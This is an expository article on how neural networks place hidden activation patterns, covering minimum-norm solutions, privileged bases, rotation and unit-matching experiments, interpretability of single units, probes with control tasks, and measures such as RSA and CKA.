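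Suppose the cat, dog and truck inputs differ enough for W₁ to give them any patterns, and the task requires only the scores 1, 0.8 and −1. The minimum representation-norm solution then puts all three patterns on a line through the origin, at about 0.78, 0.63 and −0.78. The line can point in any direction, but the cat is always 0.16 from the dog and 1.57 from the truck. This solution removes the dog's activity of 0.6 on A's second unit, which the readout never used.

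The two minimum-norm classes don't generally have the same similarity structure, even for the same function. Braun and colleagues compared them on a task with 16 items in a hierarchy. Each item's input was a random vector, and 31 outputs indicated which branches of the hierarchy it belonged to. A pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable but not an animal. In the minimum representation-norm solutions, items were more similar the closer they were in the hierarchy. In the minimum weight-norm solutions, similarity also reflected chance similarities between the random input vectors. The two classes coincide if the inputs are "whitened", so that they vary equally in all directions.

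### Elephants

Braun and colleagues illustrated how little a general solution has to reflect the task. For the same hierarchy, they chose a solution with hidden activations that form a picture of an elephant when plotted. The network still had the lowest possible error. Its similarity structure was highly organised but unrelated to the items and categories in the hierarchy.

This is less surprising than it looks because the network had 16 hidden units for its 16 items, and an invertible matrix can turn any set of 16 linearly independent patterns into any other such set. With many more items than units, a linear map couldn't give every item an arbitrary pattern.

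Braun and colleagues then did something similar with a ReLU network of 1,024 hidden units that classified MNIST digits. They optimised the trained network's weights until the patterns for 1,024 images together looked like a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. The probabilities behind each prediction could change, so this condition is looser than keeping the output the same. But they also tried using only changes that preserve the output exactly, such as rescaling and adding unread units, and these were enough to make the similarity structure stop reflecting the digits.

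The elephants were found by deliberate search, so they prove that such solutions exist but not that training finds them. Before the manipulation, ordinary training from small random weights had given the MNIST network a task-specific similarity structure. Hinton's family-tree network used weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so also pushes training towards small weights in both layers.

### Why noise in the weights matters

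Small weights and activations also have a practical advantage. Suppose that random noise disturbs all the weights of a linear network. Noise in the outgoing weights gets multiplied by the hidden activations, so large activations make it worse. Noise in the incoming weights reaches the output through the outgoing weights, so large outgoing weights make it worse. With suitably scaled noise levels, Braun and colleagues show that the expected error is proportional to

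‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² + a constant,

where ‖H‖² is the sum of all squared hidden activations on the training data and ‖W₂‖² the sum of the squared outgoing weights. The minimum representation-norm solutions are exactly those that make this as small as possible, so robustness to noise in the weights favours task-specific patterns.

In network A, the first two terms add up to 3 + 1 = 4. Stretching the second unit by 10 raises the sum to 38.64 + 1 = 39.64, while the best solution lowers it to 3.25. The stretched network is just as accurate as the others until its weights become noisy.

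Noise in the inputs doesn't favour task-specific patterns, because it passes through both layers and its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁. Requiring robustness to this noise selects the least-squares solutions, which still allow almost any hidden patterns. Braun and colleagues also looked for the solutions to one dataset that generalise best to a second, and found that this requirement too constrains only the product. A network's accuracy on new data therefore gives no information about its similarity structure in this setting.

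These results were checked on ReLU networks trained on MNIST from eight random initializations. The tests rescaled units, added units whose outputs were not used, duplicated units, or changed incoming weights in ways that made no difference on the training images.

- Under noise in the weights, the networks with rescaled, unread or duplicated units lost accuracy faster than the originals. Duplication did the least harm of the three, because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.
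- Under noise in the inputs, only the fourth change did harm. It had given weight to input directions that the training images never used, and the noise activated them.
- With almost no noise, none of the changes increased the test error.

Braun and colleagues hypothesize that this may be why artificial and biological networks often share similarity structures, since both may be under pressure to tolerate noisy parameters. However, they describe a preference for small norms as a bias rather than a general principle. Theiss and colleagues extend part of the mathematics to nonlinear networks. Under certain conditions, choosing the solution with the smallest norm again leaves a single similarity structure, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the function.

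### Comparisons and drift

Comparing two networks by their hidden patterns can be misleading if the same function allows different similarity structures. Braun and colleagues tested two common comparison methods on small linear networks with 6 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs, trained on 4 random examples. They moved each network at random among its equally good solutions, and compared both networks that computed the same function and networks that computed different ones.

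The first method, representational similarity analysis, correlates the tables of distances from two networks. Whenever either network was a least-squares solution, the correlation varied unpredictably as the networks' weights changed, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Between two minimum-norm solutions the correlation stayed constant, but it was below 1 when one network minimised the norm of its weights and the other the norm of its activations, even if both computed the same function.

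The second method fits a linear regression that predicts one network's hidden activations from the other's. Its accuracy depended mainly on the classes of the two solutions and was only slightly higher on average when the networks computed the same function. Task-agnostic patterns were good predictors because they retain much detail about the input. Predicting task-agnostic patterns from task-specific ones worked worst, because the task-specific network discards details that a regression cannot recover.

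The point about lost details also applies to nonlinear networks. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, count two representations as similar if they contain the same information about the input. Two such representations also contain the same information about any task whose answer the input determines. The converse is false, because two networks can keep everything a task requires but discard different details that it doesn't require. One animal classifier might keep fur colour, while another keeps the direction the animal faces.

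A single network can also place its patterns differently over time while behaving the same. Neuroscientists have found that the activity a familiar stimulus evokes in an animal's brain can change over time although perception and behaviour appear stable. They call this representational drift and have observed it in several species and brain regions. In their wandering networks, Braun and colleagues fitted a linear readout to the hidden patterns at the start and then kept it fixed. Its error rose quickly, while the network's own output layer kept adjusting and the output stayed correct.

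A rotation alone can cause this. If A drifts until its patterns match those of B, the old readout (1, 0) gives 0.6, 0 and −0.6 instead of 1, 0.8 and −1, even though the distances between patterns haven't changed. The simulation shows that patterns can drift without a change of function, but a regression task with four examples can't settle whether the drift in animal brains is harmless in this way.

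### When equal outputs fix the last layer

In the cases so far, the outputs place few limits on the hidden patterns, but under certain conditions they strongly limit the patterns in the last hidden layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider networks that compute a score w_c·h for each class c from the last hidden pattern h and the readout weights w_c. These networks get each class's probability by dividing the exponential of its score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. Most classifiers work this way, as do language models such as GPT-2, where the classes are the possible next tokens.

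Suppose that two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input. The proof compares their last hidden patterns, h and h′, in four steps:

1. Dividing the probability of class a by the probability of class b cancels the sum over all classes. The logarithm of the ratio is (w_a − w_b)·h.
2. The probabilities are the same in both networks, so (w_a − w_b)·h = (w′_a − w′_b)·h′.
3. If the layer has M units, we choose M pairs of classes and write the M differences between readout weights as the columns of a matrix, L for the first network and L′ for the second. This gives Lᵀh = L′ᵀh′.
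4. If both matrices are invertible, h = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀh′. The same matrix converts h′ into h for every input.

The last step needs M independent differences, so there must be at least M + 1 classes. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. GPT-2 easily meets it, with about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 units in its last layer. Many image classifiers have too few classes to meet it. A ResNet-18 normally has 512 units in its last hidden layer, but the ten classes of CIFAR-10 give only nine independent differences. The other 503 dimensions have no effect on the probabilities, so the theorem does not constrain them. The MNIST network with the elephants also had too few classes, with ten for its 1,024 hidden units.

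Even where the theorem applies, equal outputs don't determine the distances between patterns, because an invertible linear map can stretch one direction by a factor of 10. That stretch is what brought the cat closer to the truck than to the dog. Equal outputs do determine which distinctions a linear readout can make, so if some readout separates animals from vehicles in one network, another readout does so equally well in the other. The theorem also relates two trained networks only to each other. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) contrasts this with the more usual question in the field, which is whether a network has recovered the true variables behind its data.

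Real networks never have exactly equal outputs, so Roeder and colleagues tested how close their patterns come to being linear maps of each other. They used the average canonical correlation, which is 1 if one set of patterns is a linear map of the other and 0 if the two are unrelated. In a simulation built to meet all the conditions, with 18 classes and two hidden dimensions, a linear map almost aligned two networks after about 4,000 training steps. In networks that learned to match the top and bottom halves of CIFAR-10 photographs, the correlation rose with the amount of data and with network width, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units. Across four sizes of GPT-2, they found higher correlations in the last layer than in three earlier ones. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't strictly test it, since the four models have last layers of different widths and give different probabilities.

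### When outputs are only nearly equal

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two networks can give nearly equal probabilities without having nearly the same patterns, even up to a linear map. They measured the gap between the probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each input, this is the average of log(p/p′) over the classes, weighted by p, where p and p′ are the probabilities that the first and second networks give to a class. It is zero only if the probabilities are equal, and training a classifier in the usual way amounts to reducing a quantity of this type.

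The construction assumes at least M + 1 classes and networks flexible enough to compute any function. It is easiest to picture with two hidden units, where the readout weights for the classes lie around a circle of radius ρ and the pattern for each input points most nearly towards the weights for its own class. In the second network, the classes are shuffled around the circle and the patterns move with them, so each pattern keeps its length and its angle to the weights for its own class. Cats might have dogs as neighbours in the first network and trucks in the second. With a suitable shuffle, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

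The two networks give the highest probability to the same class for every input but differ in which class they rank second. As ρ grows, the top class takes nearly all the probability, so this difference has little effect on the outputs. In the numerical example of Nielsen and colleagues, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. Two networks can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still differ in which classes they represent as similar.

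Nielsen and colleagues saw something like this when they trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a last hidden layer of only two units. Trucks and automobiles were neighbours every time, but in one network the trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost identical test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, and the average canonical correlation between their patterns was 0.55. This is an imperfect illustration of the theorem, because the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, which is not small, and two dimensions are very few for ten classes. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar patterns.

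The result depends on how near-equality is measured. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) compares scores (logits) instead of probabilities. Two classes with probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion contribute almost nothing to the KL divergence, but their scores differ by about 7. If the scores of two networks are close enough on average, and vary in as many independent directions as the last layer has dimensions, the networks' last hidden patterns must be close to linear maps of each other.

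A small KL divergence gives the same guarantee only if no class has a probability below some minimum τ in either network. The mean squared difference between the scores is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. For a language model with 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. The KL divergence would have to be below about 0.00000004 for the bound to guarantee a mean squared difference under 1, so it has little practical value for language models.

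The choice of measure matters in distillation, where a "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". Students usually learn by reducing the KL divergence between their outputs and the teacher's. In experiments on artificial data and images, Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained to match the teacher's scores instead had last-layer patterns closer to a linear map of the teacher's. On a set of images with labelled attributes, linear readouts also recovered those attributes better from these students than from students trained on the KL divergence.

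## Why the choice of units is not entirely free

In a linear network, the next layer's weights can undo any rotation of the hidden patterns. But most hidden layers put each unit's total through a nonlinear function, such as a ReLU, that acts on one unit at a time. If a rotation mixes the totals before this step, the next layer often can't undo the effect. Feldman made this point about thresholds in 1986, and network A shows how much damage a rotation can do.

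### What a ReLU does to a rotation

Suppose network A's values are totals that have not yet gone through a ReLU. The ReLU leaves the cat at (1, 0) and the dog at (0.8, 0.6), and it moves the truck from (−1, 0) to (0, 0). The table shows the patterns the ReLU produces if we change the totals first. The quarter turn moves every point (x, y) to (−y, x).

| Change before the ReLU | Cat | Dog | Truck | Cat to dog |
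|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0) | 0.63 |
| Swap the two units | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | 0.63 |
| Quarter turn | (0, 1) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0) | 0.2 |
| 53-degree turn | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.63 |

Swapping the units does no harm, because the ReLU applies the same function to both. The quarter turn takes the dog to (−0.6, 0.8), which the ReLU then changes to (0, 0.8). Before the turn, readout weights of (0, 1) gave the cat 0, the dog 0.6 and the truck 0. Afterwards only the second unit is ever active, and no linear readout can produce those scores. A fox with totals of (0.8, 0.1) would also end up at (0, 0.8), so no later layer could tell it from the dog.

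The 53-degree turn that produces network B loses no information about these three inputs. It would lose information about others, such as an input at (0, 1), which it takes to (−0.8, 0.6), because the ReLU then sets the negative value to zero. Whether a rotation loses information therefore depends on which values it pushes below zero. If large biases kept every total positive, the ReLU would change nothing and the units could be chosen as freely as in a linear layer. The only linear changes that the next layer can undo for every possible input are reorderings and positive rescalings of the units.

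A set of directions used as axes is called a basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when something about the architecture, such as an activation function, makes the directions of single units special. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at a language model's input, are the paper's example of a layer without a privileged basis. As in a linear network, the weights that follow can undo any invertible change to the embeddings, so there is no reason to expect any one position in the list to be special.

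Elhage and colleagues add that a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features line up with units, but only makes it worth asking whether they do. Experiments are needed to determine whether single units matter to a trained network and whether two networks end up with the same ones.

### Rotating a layer and retraining the rest

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether a trained network can adapt to an arbitrary rotation. They started with a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 92% accuracy, and proceeded layer by layer:

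1. They multiplied the first layer's totals by a random rotation matrix, before the nonlinearity.
2. They froze that layer and retrained all the layers after it on the same photographs.
3. They rotated the second layer's totals, froze the first two layers and retrained the rest, and so on up the network.

Retraining did not restore the accuracy, even though it should have if the basis didn't matter. The error rose substantially, and it rose further as Brown and colleagues rotated and froze more layers. The damage was about as great as if the frozen layers had kept random, untrained weights. Retraining also failed to restore the accuracy when they rotated and froze one layer at a time, and the damage was greater for later layers than for early ones.

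This is good evidence that the nonlinearity matters in practice as well as in two-unit examples. The experiment shows that bases are not all equally good for features a network has already learned, but it doesn't show that the original basis was the only good one. A random rotation of a whole layer is a drastic change, and the frozen layer could not adjust its weights to suit it. If the rotation had been in place from the start of training, the layer could have learned weights that cancelled it.

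### How closely units match across seeds

Brown and colleagues then asked whether networks trained from different starting weights arrive at the same basis. For each layer, they looked for the reordering of one network's units that gave the highest total correlation with the other's. If the two layers differed only in the order of their units, the average correlation between matched units would be 1.

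Earlier work gave some reason to expect good matches in wide networks. Other researchers had reordered the units of one network to match another's, then measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of weights. In wide CIFAR-10 networks the error rose by less than 2 percentage points, which looked like a sign that wide networks learn nearly the same units in a different order.

Brown and colleagues repeated the test on versions of a ResNet-20 up to 32 times the standard width. The rise in error shrank with width, as before, but the correlation between matched units stayed almost constant and well below 1. They suggest instead that the error shrank because wide networks tolerate noise better. If so, each network's weights can act as noise to the other. Two results support this. The rise in error also shrank with width when they didn't reorder the units, and averaging a trained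 network's weights with random weights of the same size did less harm in wide networks.

At all but the narrowest widths, units matched better between two untrained networks than between two trained ones. This may be because units with random weights mostly respond to the same few strong properties of an image, such as overall brightness, which makes matching units easy to find.

The networks agreed much better when they shared their first few layers. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its early layers into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. Freezing just two blocks of layers considerably improved the match between later units, both in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer trained on the much larger ImageNet. When they attached the lower part of one network directly to the upper part of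 the other, with no reordering or connecting layer in between, the error was lower than without the shared layers.

The cause of this alignment is less clear. These networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers and add it back in. Brown and colleagues suspected that this linear path through the network might align the later layers with the frozen ones. To test this, they made the path fully linear by removing the nonlinearity that a ResNet-20 normally applies after each skip connection. The results hardly changed. But both versions kept their skip connections, so some of the agreement may come from frozen values passed forward unchanged.

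Together, these experiments show that a network can work equally well with many different bases, though not with every basis. Early layers seem to influence which one the later layers adopt.

### Single units and random directions

Researchers often label a hidden unit by collecting the images that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. The dispute over interpreting units began when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) applied this method to single units and then to random directions in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They scored each image along a random direction by taking a weighted sum of all the units' activations, with random weights.

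In an MNIST network, the images with the highest values on one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those with the highest values along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The random directions looked just as meaningful as the units, both in this network and in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the semantic information is in the space as a whole rather than in individual units.

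Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter test. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, mostly down to the pixel. Each unit of a convolutional layer produces a map of its activity across the image. Bau and colleagues enlarged the maps to the size of the images and kept only the regions above a high threshold, which the unit exceeded at just 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. They then scored each unit against each concept:

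score = (area where the unit's regions and the concept overlap) / (area covered by either).

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels and lamps also cover 1,000, an overlap of 80 pixels is enough, since 80/1,920 ≈ 0.042. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, human raters could interpret 194 of the 256 units. They still accepted the automatic label for 71% of these, compared with 91% for labels written by people.

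Bau and colleagues then rotated this layer's activations at random and counted again. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the work, found a significant loss in both networks tested.

The rotation did not reduce accuracy because Bau and colleagues rotated the layer's output and had the rest of the network start by rotating it back, so its answers had to stay the same. Brown and colleagues instead rotated the totals before the nonlinearity, where information can be lost, so both results can be true of the same layer.

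The disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues comes largely from differences in method. Looking at the top images along a direction tests whether the space is well organised, and it would give coherent results for almost any direction. Suppose a layer has collapsed, so that each class sits at its own point. The top images along any direction will then all come from the class whose point lies furthest along it. In the MNIST experiment, the top images for one random direction were all 2s. This method also ignores everything below the top few images and lets people find a common theme after the fact.

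*Network Dissection* fixes the list of concepts in advance, and its score falls when a unit responds in the wrong places or misses the right ones. A random direction in a layer of 256 units gives each unit a weight of around 1/16 in size, so its strongest responses come from many different units and rarely fit one concept. But the method is biased, because it can't score a direction for responding to something nobody labelled. The 80% drop shows that units align better than random directions with things people have names for.

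Silencing a unit tests whether the network uses it, regardless of how people would label it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compares removing single units with removing random directions. To remove a direction, the researchers rotated the layer, set one of the new coordinates to zero and looked at what the network got wrong. Removing a unit affected particular classes more selectively than removing a random direction did. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but only slightly. Szegedy and colleagues were therefore wrong that units are no different from random directions.

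### Whether the same axes recur

A unit can be special within its own network without having a counterpart in any other. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, tested for counterparts by pairing the units of two networks as well as possible and measuring the average correlation between partners. They allowed a unit to be shared among several partners so that they could compare layers of different sizes. They then rotated one network's patterns by increasing amounts and paired the units again. If the networks shared only the distances between patterns, rotation should not change the correlation.

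The correlation fell steadily as the rotation increased. This happened in early and late layers, for two ResNet-20s with different seeds, for a ResNet-20 and a VGG-16, and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Khosla and Williams conclude that the networks converge on similar but not identical axes.

Brown and colleagues describe much the same kind of network as evidence against convergence, but they compared trained units with the units of untrained networks, whereas Khosla and Williams compared them with rotated versions of the same patterns. The rotated baseline is better for isolating the effect of the axes, because an untrained network has a different similarity structure as well as different axes. Trained units match better than random directions would, but the match is far from perfect, which counts against any claim that training leads to one set of units.

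One explanation for the partial agreement is that the task has few good solutions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues mathematically that sufficiently hard tasks force networks to develop the same axes, down to single units. But the theory concerns minimal solutions, and Brown and colleagues' networks had far more units than they needed. Their units may have matched poorly for that reason, or because classifying CIFAR-10 isn't hard in the sense the theory requires.

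Researchers have asked the same question about brains. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, note that the usual methods compare the geometry of a population's activity and leave out how single neurons are tuned. Their completed study, published in 2026, found that networks for vision and hearing and the sensory areas of the brain have axes that match across systems better than rotated axes do.

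### Language models and the optimiser

In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a set of values called the residual stream. Layers read from it and write to it through weighted sums, and no activation function acts on its units one by one. *Toy Models of Superposition* therefore lists it, along with word embeddings, as an example of a layer without a privileged basis. Researchers have nevertheless found unusually large activations in some of its units.

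In 2023, Elhage and two colleagues studied this with a procedure similar to the rotation experiment. According to Brown and colleagues, Elhage's team showed that transformers can learn representations in the residual stream that don't depend on its axes. If the architecture doesn't need the axes, they may become special because of how training updates the weights.

Training can favour some axes even if the network's architecture doesn't, and the main suspected cause is Adam, the optimiser that trains most language models. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and this direction is the same however we rotate the axes. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (12, 5). Adam changes both weights by the same amount, so its step lies at 45 degrees to the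 first axis, while the gradient lies at about 23 degrees. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (13, 0), Adam changes only the first weight and its step lies along the gradient. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes.

The effect on language models seems real but small. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the residual streams of 12 models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. They matched each unit in one model with the most strongly correlated unit in another, then measured the pair's correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after random rotations and after the best rotation they could find.

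The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. It was higher with the original axes for all 12 pairs of models, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the 0.27 doesn't depend on the axes, because with hundreds of units, even random directions will usually include a fairly good match for anything. The best rotation gave a much higher correlation than the original axes. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical". They found the same order (random lowest, then original, then best) when they matched units to people's brain responses while reading, and to properties of words and sentences such as grammatical correctness or emotional tone. They note that in vision networks, the original axes come much closer to the best rotation.

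De Varda and colleagues also followed pairs of models that differed in their seed and the order of their training text. Before training, the original axes had an advantage of only 0.003 over random ones, which was not statistically significant. By the end, the advantage had grown to about 0.014, mostly late in training. This suggests that it comes from training, and the Adam optimizer is a plausible cause. Training also adjusts the weights through which ordinary hidden units write to the stream. If a few of these units supply most of the input to one position in the stream, that position may take on their tuning. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

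### When one unit comes to stand for one thing

Some training methods favour particular axes because they act on units separately. A penalty on the sum of absolute activations does this, while a penalty on the sum of squared activations doesn't, because rotation leaves the sum of squares unchanged. Network A's cat pattern, (1, 0), has an absolute sum of 1, whereas the same pattern in network B, (0.6, 0.8), has an absolute sum of 1.4. Penalising the absolute sum favours sparse patterns, in which few units are active at once. De Varda and colleagues found a related kind of sparsity in language models, although they didn't examine the effect of penalties. When they trained linear readouts for properties of words and sentences, the weights were concentrated on fewer units with the original axes than after random rotations.

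Dropout turns off a random selection of units at each training step, so a network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Results are mixed on whether this spreads information across more units. In small networks trained on artificial data, local codes become more common as dropout increases, perhaps because such codes make a network more resistant to the loss of other units. Bau and colleagues found that an AlexNet trained without dropout had more detectors for textures and fewer for objects than one trained with it.

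They also found far fewer detectors in an AlexNet with batch normalisation, which gives each unit a standard mean and spread, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% instead of 50.0%). They guess that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. This is doubtful as it stands, because batch normalisation acts on each unit separately and doesn't remove the correlations between them. Three other networks that differed from the original only in their starting weights had about as many detectors as it did, so the drop is unlikely to be due to the starting weights.

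The training task affects which detectors appear. Bau and colleagues found hardly any colour detectors in a network that had learned to colour black-and-white pictures, since its inputs contained no colour. Networks trained to recognise places had more object detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, presumably because a bedroom or a kitchen is easiest to identify by the objects in it. Widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units also produced many more detectors at nearly the same accuracy, but going to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts.

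Psychologists have looked for local codes with much stricter criteria. In *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, Vankov and Bowers (2017) tested whether networks develop local codes when trained on arbitrary tasks, where similar inputs require unrelated outputs. They tested this because distributed codes cause interference in such tasks, which local codes would avoid.

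Vankov and Bowers trained networks with one hidden layer to connect random input patterns to random output patterns. They measured a hidden unit's selectivity for an input as the smallest difference between its activation for that input and its activation for any other. A unit that was fully on for one input and off for all the rest would score 1, and they counted a score of at least 0.5 as a local code. They varied the number of active inputs, the size of the hidden layer and the number of pairs across 36 conditions, and found no local codes, even when they lowered the criterion to 0.3. They also found none when ten random patterns shared each output. Local codes appeared only when the inputs were photographs of faces and several photographs shared an output.

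How the outputs are coded may matter too. In simulations with artificial data, giving each class its own output unit makes local codes in the hidden layer much rarer. Image classifiers also have one output unit per class, but the detectors found in them are consistent with this result, because a unit can pass the *Network Dissection* test while responding to many other things, and a lamp detector in a network that classifies places doesn't correspond to any output.

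Local codes have appeared more reliably in networks that must keep several items active at once. Suppose that four words have the distributed patterns (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). The first two add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do the last two, so the total doesn't show which pair is present. With one unit per word, every pair gives a different total. In earlier simulations of short-term memory, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues found many hidden units that responded to a single letter or word, and they found more of these units when the network had to remember more words.

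## How to test for similarity and for arbitrary placement

A score for the similarity between two sets of activation patterns means little until we know what score to expect if the claim being tested is false, as the disagreement between Brown and colleagues on one side and Khosla and Williams on the other illustrates. One network is enough to test whether similar inputs get similar patterns, but we need at least two to test whether the placement of those patterns is arbitrary.

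### Similarity within one network

Suppose we have a trained classifier and some images it has never seen. For each picture of a cat, we choose another picture of a cat and an image from a different class, and check which one's activation pattern in a given layer is closer to that of the first picture. The second cat will be closer in about 50% of these comparisons if the layer doesn't group images by class, and in 100% if every image is closer to all the others in its class than to any image outside it. This percentage doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, so we can compare it across layers.

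The test needs two baselines: the same share calculated from the raw pixels, and the share in the same network before training. If the trained layer does no better than the pixels, it has only preserved similarities already in the images. If it does no better than the untrained network, training has contributed nothing. The images have to be new to the network because a layer can map all the training images of a class to one point and still scatter new images of that class.

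Distances can mislead even with these baselines, because the network doesn't calculate them. Bullinaria's *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (1994) analysed a version of NETtalk with 300 hidden units that pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly. Clustering the average patterns gave the familiar tree, with vowels, consonants and silent letters in separate groups. But clustering the patterns for single words put "pint" with "tint" instead of with words that share its long vowel. The distances were nearly all alike (mean 4.0, standard deviation 0.6), so small differences decided the grouping. Two patterns can be close overall and still far apart in the one direction that the output weights use to choose the vowel.

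Bullinaria's solution was to project the patterns onto the output weights. For the last hidden layer of a classifier, this amounts to measuring distances between class scores instead of between hidden patterns. In network A, the cat is then 0.2 from the dog and 2 from the truck, and stretching the second unit, which the readout doesn't use, doesn't change these distances. But this method misses anything the layer represents that the readout doesn't use. Earlier layers also have no single readout of this kind, because further nonlinear steps follow them. It is therefore worth reporting the distances between hidden patterns as well.

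### Probes and random labels

A probe is a linear readout trained to test whether a weighted sum of a layer's activations can recover some property of the input. A flexible probe can succeed regardless of what the layer represents. Bullinaria looked for the direction in his network's hidden space that best separated words with a long "i" from words with a short one. With 160 words he found perfect separation, but he also found it when he assigned the words to the two groups at random.

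With all 511 words, 98% of the variance along the best direction lay between the true groups, compared with 61% for random groups. He could still find a direction that classified every word into its random group. This is expected, because a flat boundary can usually separate randomly labelled points until there are about twice as many points as dimensions, and 511 is less than 600. When tested on new non-words, the direction for the true groups also failed to classify them properly, even when the network pronounced them correctly.

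Testing a probe on new text doesn't always rule out memorisation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) considers probes for properties of words, such as their part of speech. Most words in a test text also occur in the training text, so a probe can do well by memorising words. The paper's control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Hewitt and Liang train the same kind of probe on the random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. They call the difference selectivity.

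Suppose a probe separates the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 from the four vehicle classes. Ten classes can be divided into six and four in 210 ways, and in a fully collapsed layer, where the class means are equally far apart, a linear probe can make any of these divisions equally well. The probe's success would then show that the layer separates the ten classes, but not that it represents animals as a group. A suitable control is to train the same probe on random divisions and check whether the animal-vehicle division is easier to learn.

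### What two networks might share

The table lists the results we would expect for different degrees of agreement between two networks with different seeds. "Unit by unit" means comparing the first unit of one network with the first unit of the other, and so on.

| What the networks share | Unit by unit | Best one-to-one matching | Similarity structures | A readout transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
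| The same units in the same order | High | High | Alike | Directly |
| The same units in a different order | Low | High | Alike | After reordering |
| Only the distances between patterns | Low | No better than after a random rotation | Alike | After a rotation |
| Only information that a linear readout can recover | Low | Low | Can differ | After a linear map |
| Nothing | Low | Low | No more alike than with shuffled inputs | Never |

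The result in the first row would refute the claim that placement is arbitrary. In the second row, only the numbering of the units is arbitrary. In the third row, which is the strongest form of the claim, the units are no more special than any other set of axes. The rotation experiments of Khosla and Williams suggest that real vision networks fall between the second and third rows.

### Measures of agreement

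Let X be the table of activations for one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Let Y be the same kind of table for a layer of another network, given the same inputs in the same order. We first subtract each column's average from the values in that column.

In **one-to-one matching**, Brown and colleagues look for the reordering of units that gives the highest average correlation between paired units. A standard assignment algorithm finds this reordering without trying every possible order.

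**Best rotation**, or orthogonal Procrustes, finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings XQ closest to Y. Klabunde and colleagues give a formula for the remaining distance. If we scale both tables so that each table's squared entries add up to 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2s, where s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY and equals 1 for a perfect fit.

**Linear regression** predicts X from Y with the best matrix B. The score is the share of the variance in X that the prediction accounts for:

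R² = 1 − ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA), which Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, correlates the two layers' tables of distances:

RSA = corr(d_X(i, j), d_Y(i, j)), over all pairs of inputs i < j.

The researcher has to choose how to measure the distance between two patterns. Many studies use 1 minus their correlation, but a rotation can change this score, because the correlation involves each pattern's average over the units and this average depends on the axes. A rotation does not change the ordinary straight-line distance.

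**Linear centred kernel alignment** (CKA) comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every unit of X and every unit of Y. This sum equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of their dot product in one network times their dot product in the other. CKA therefore compares similarity structures, like RSA, but uses dot products instead of distances.

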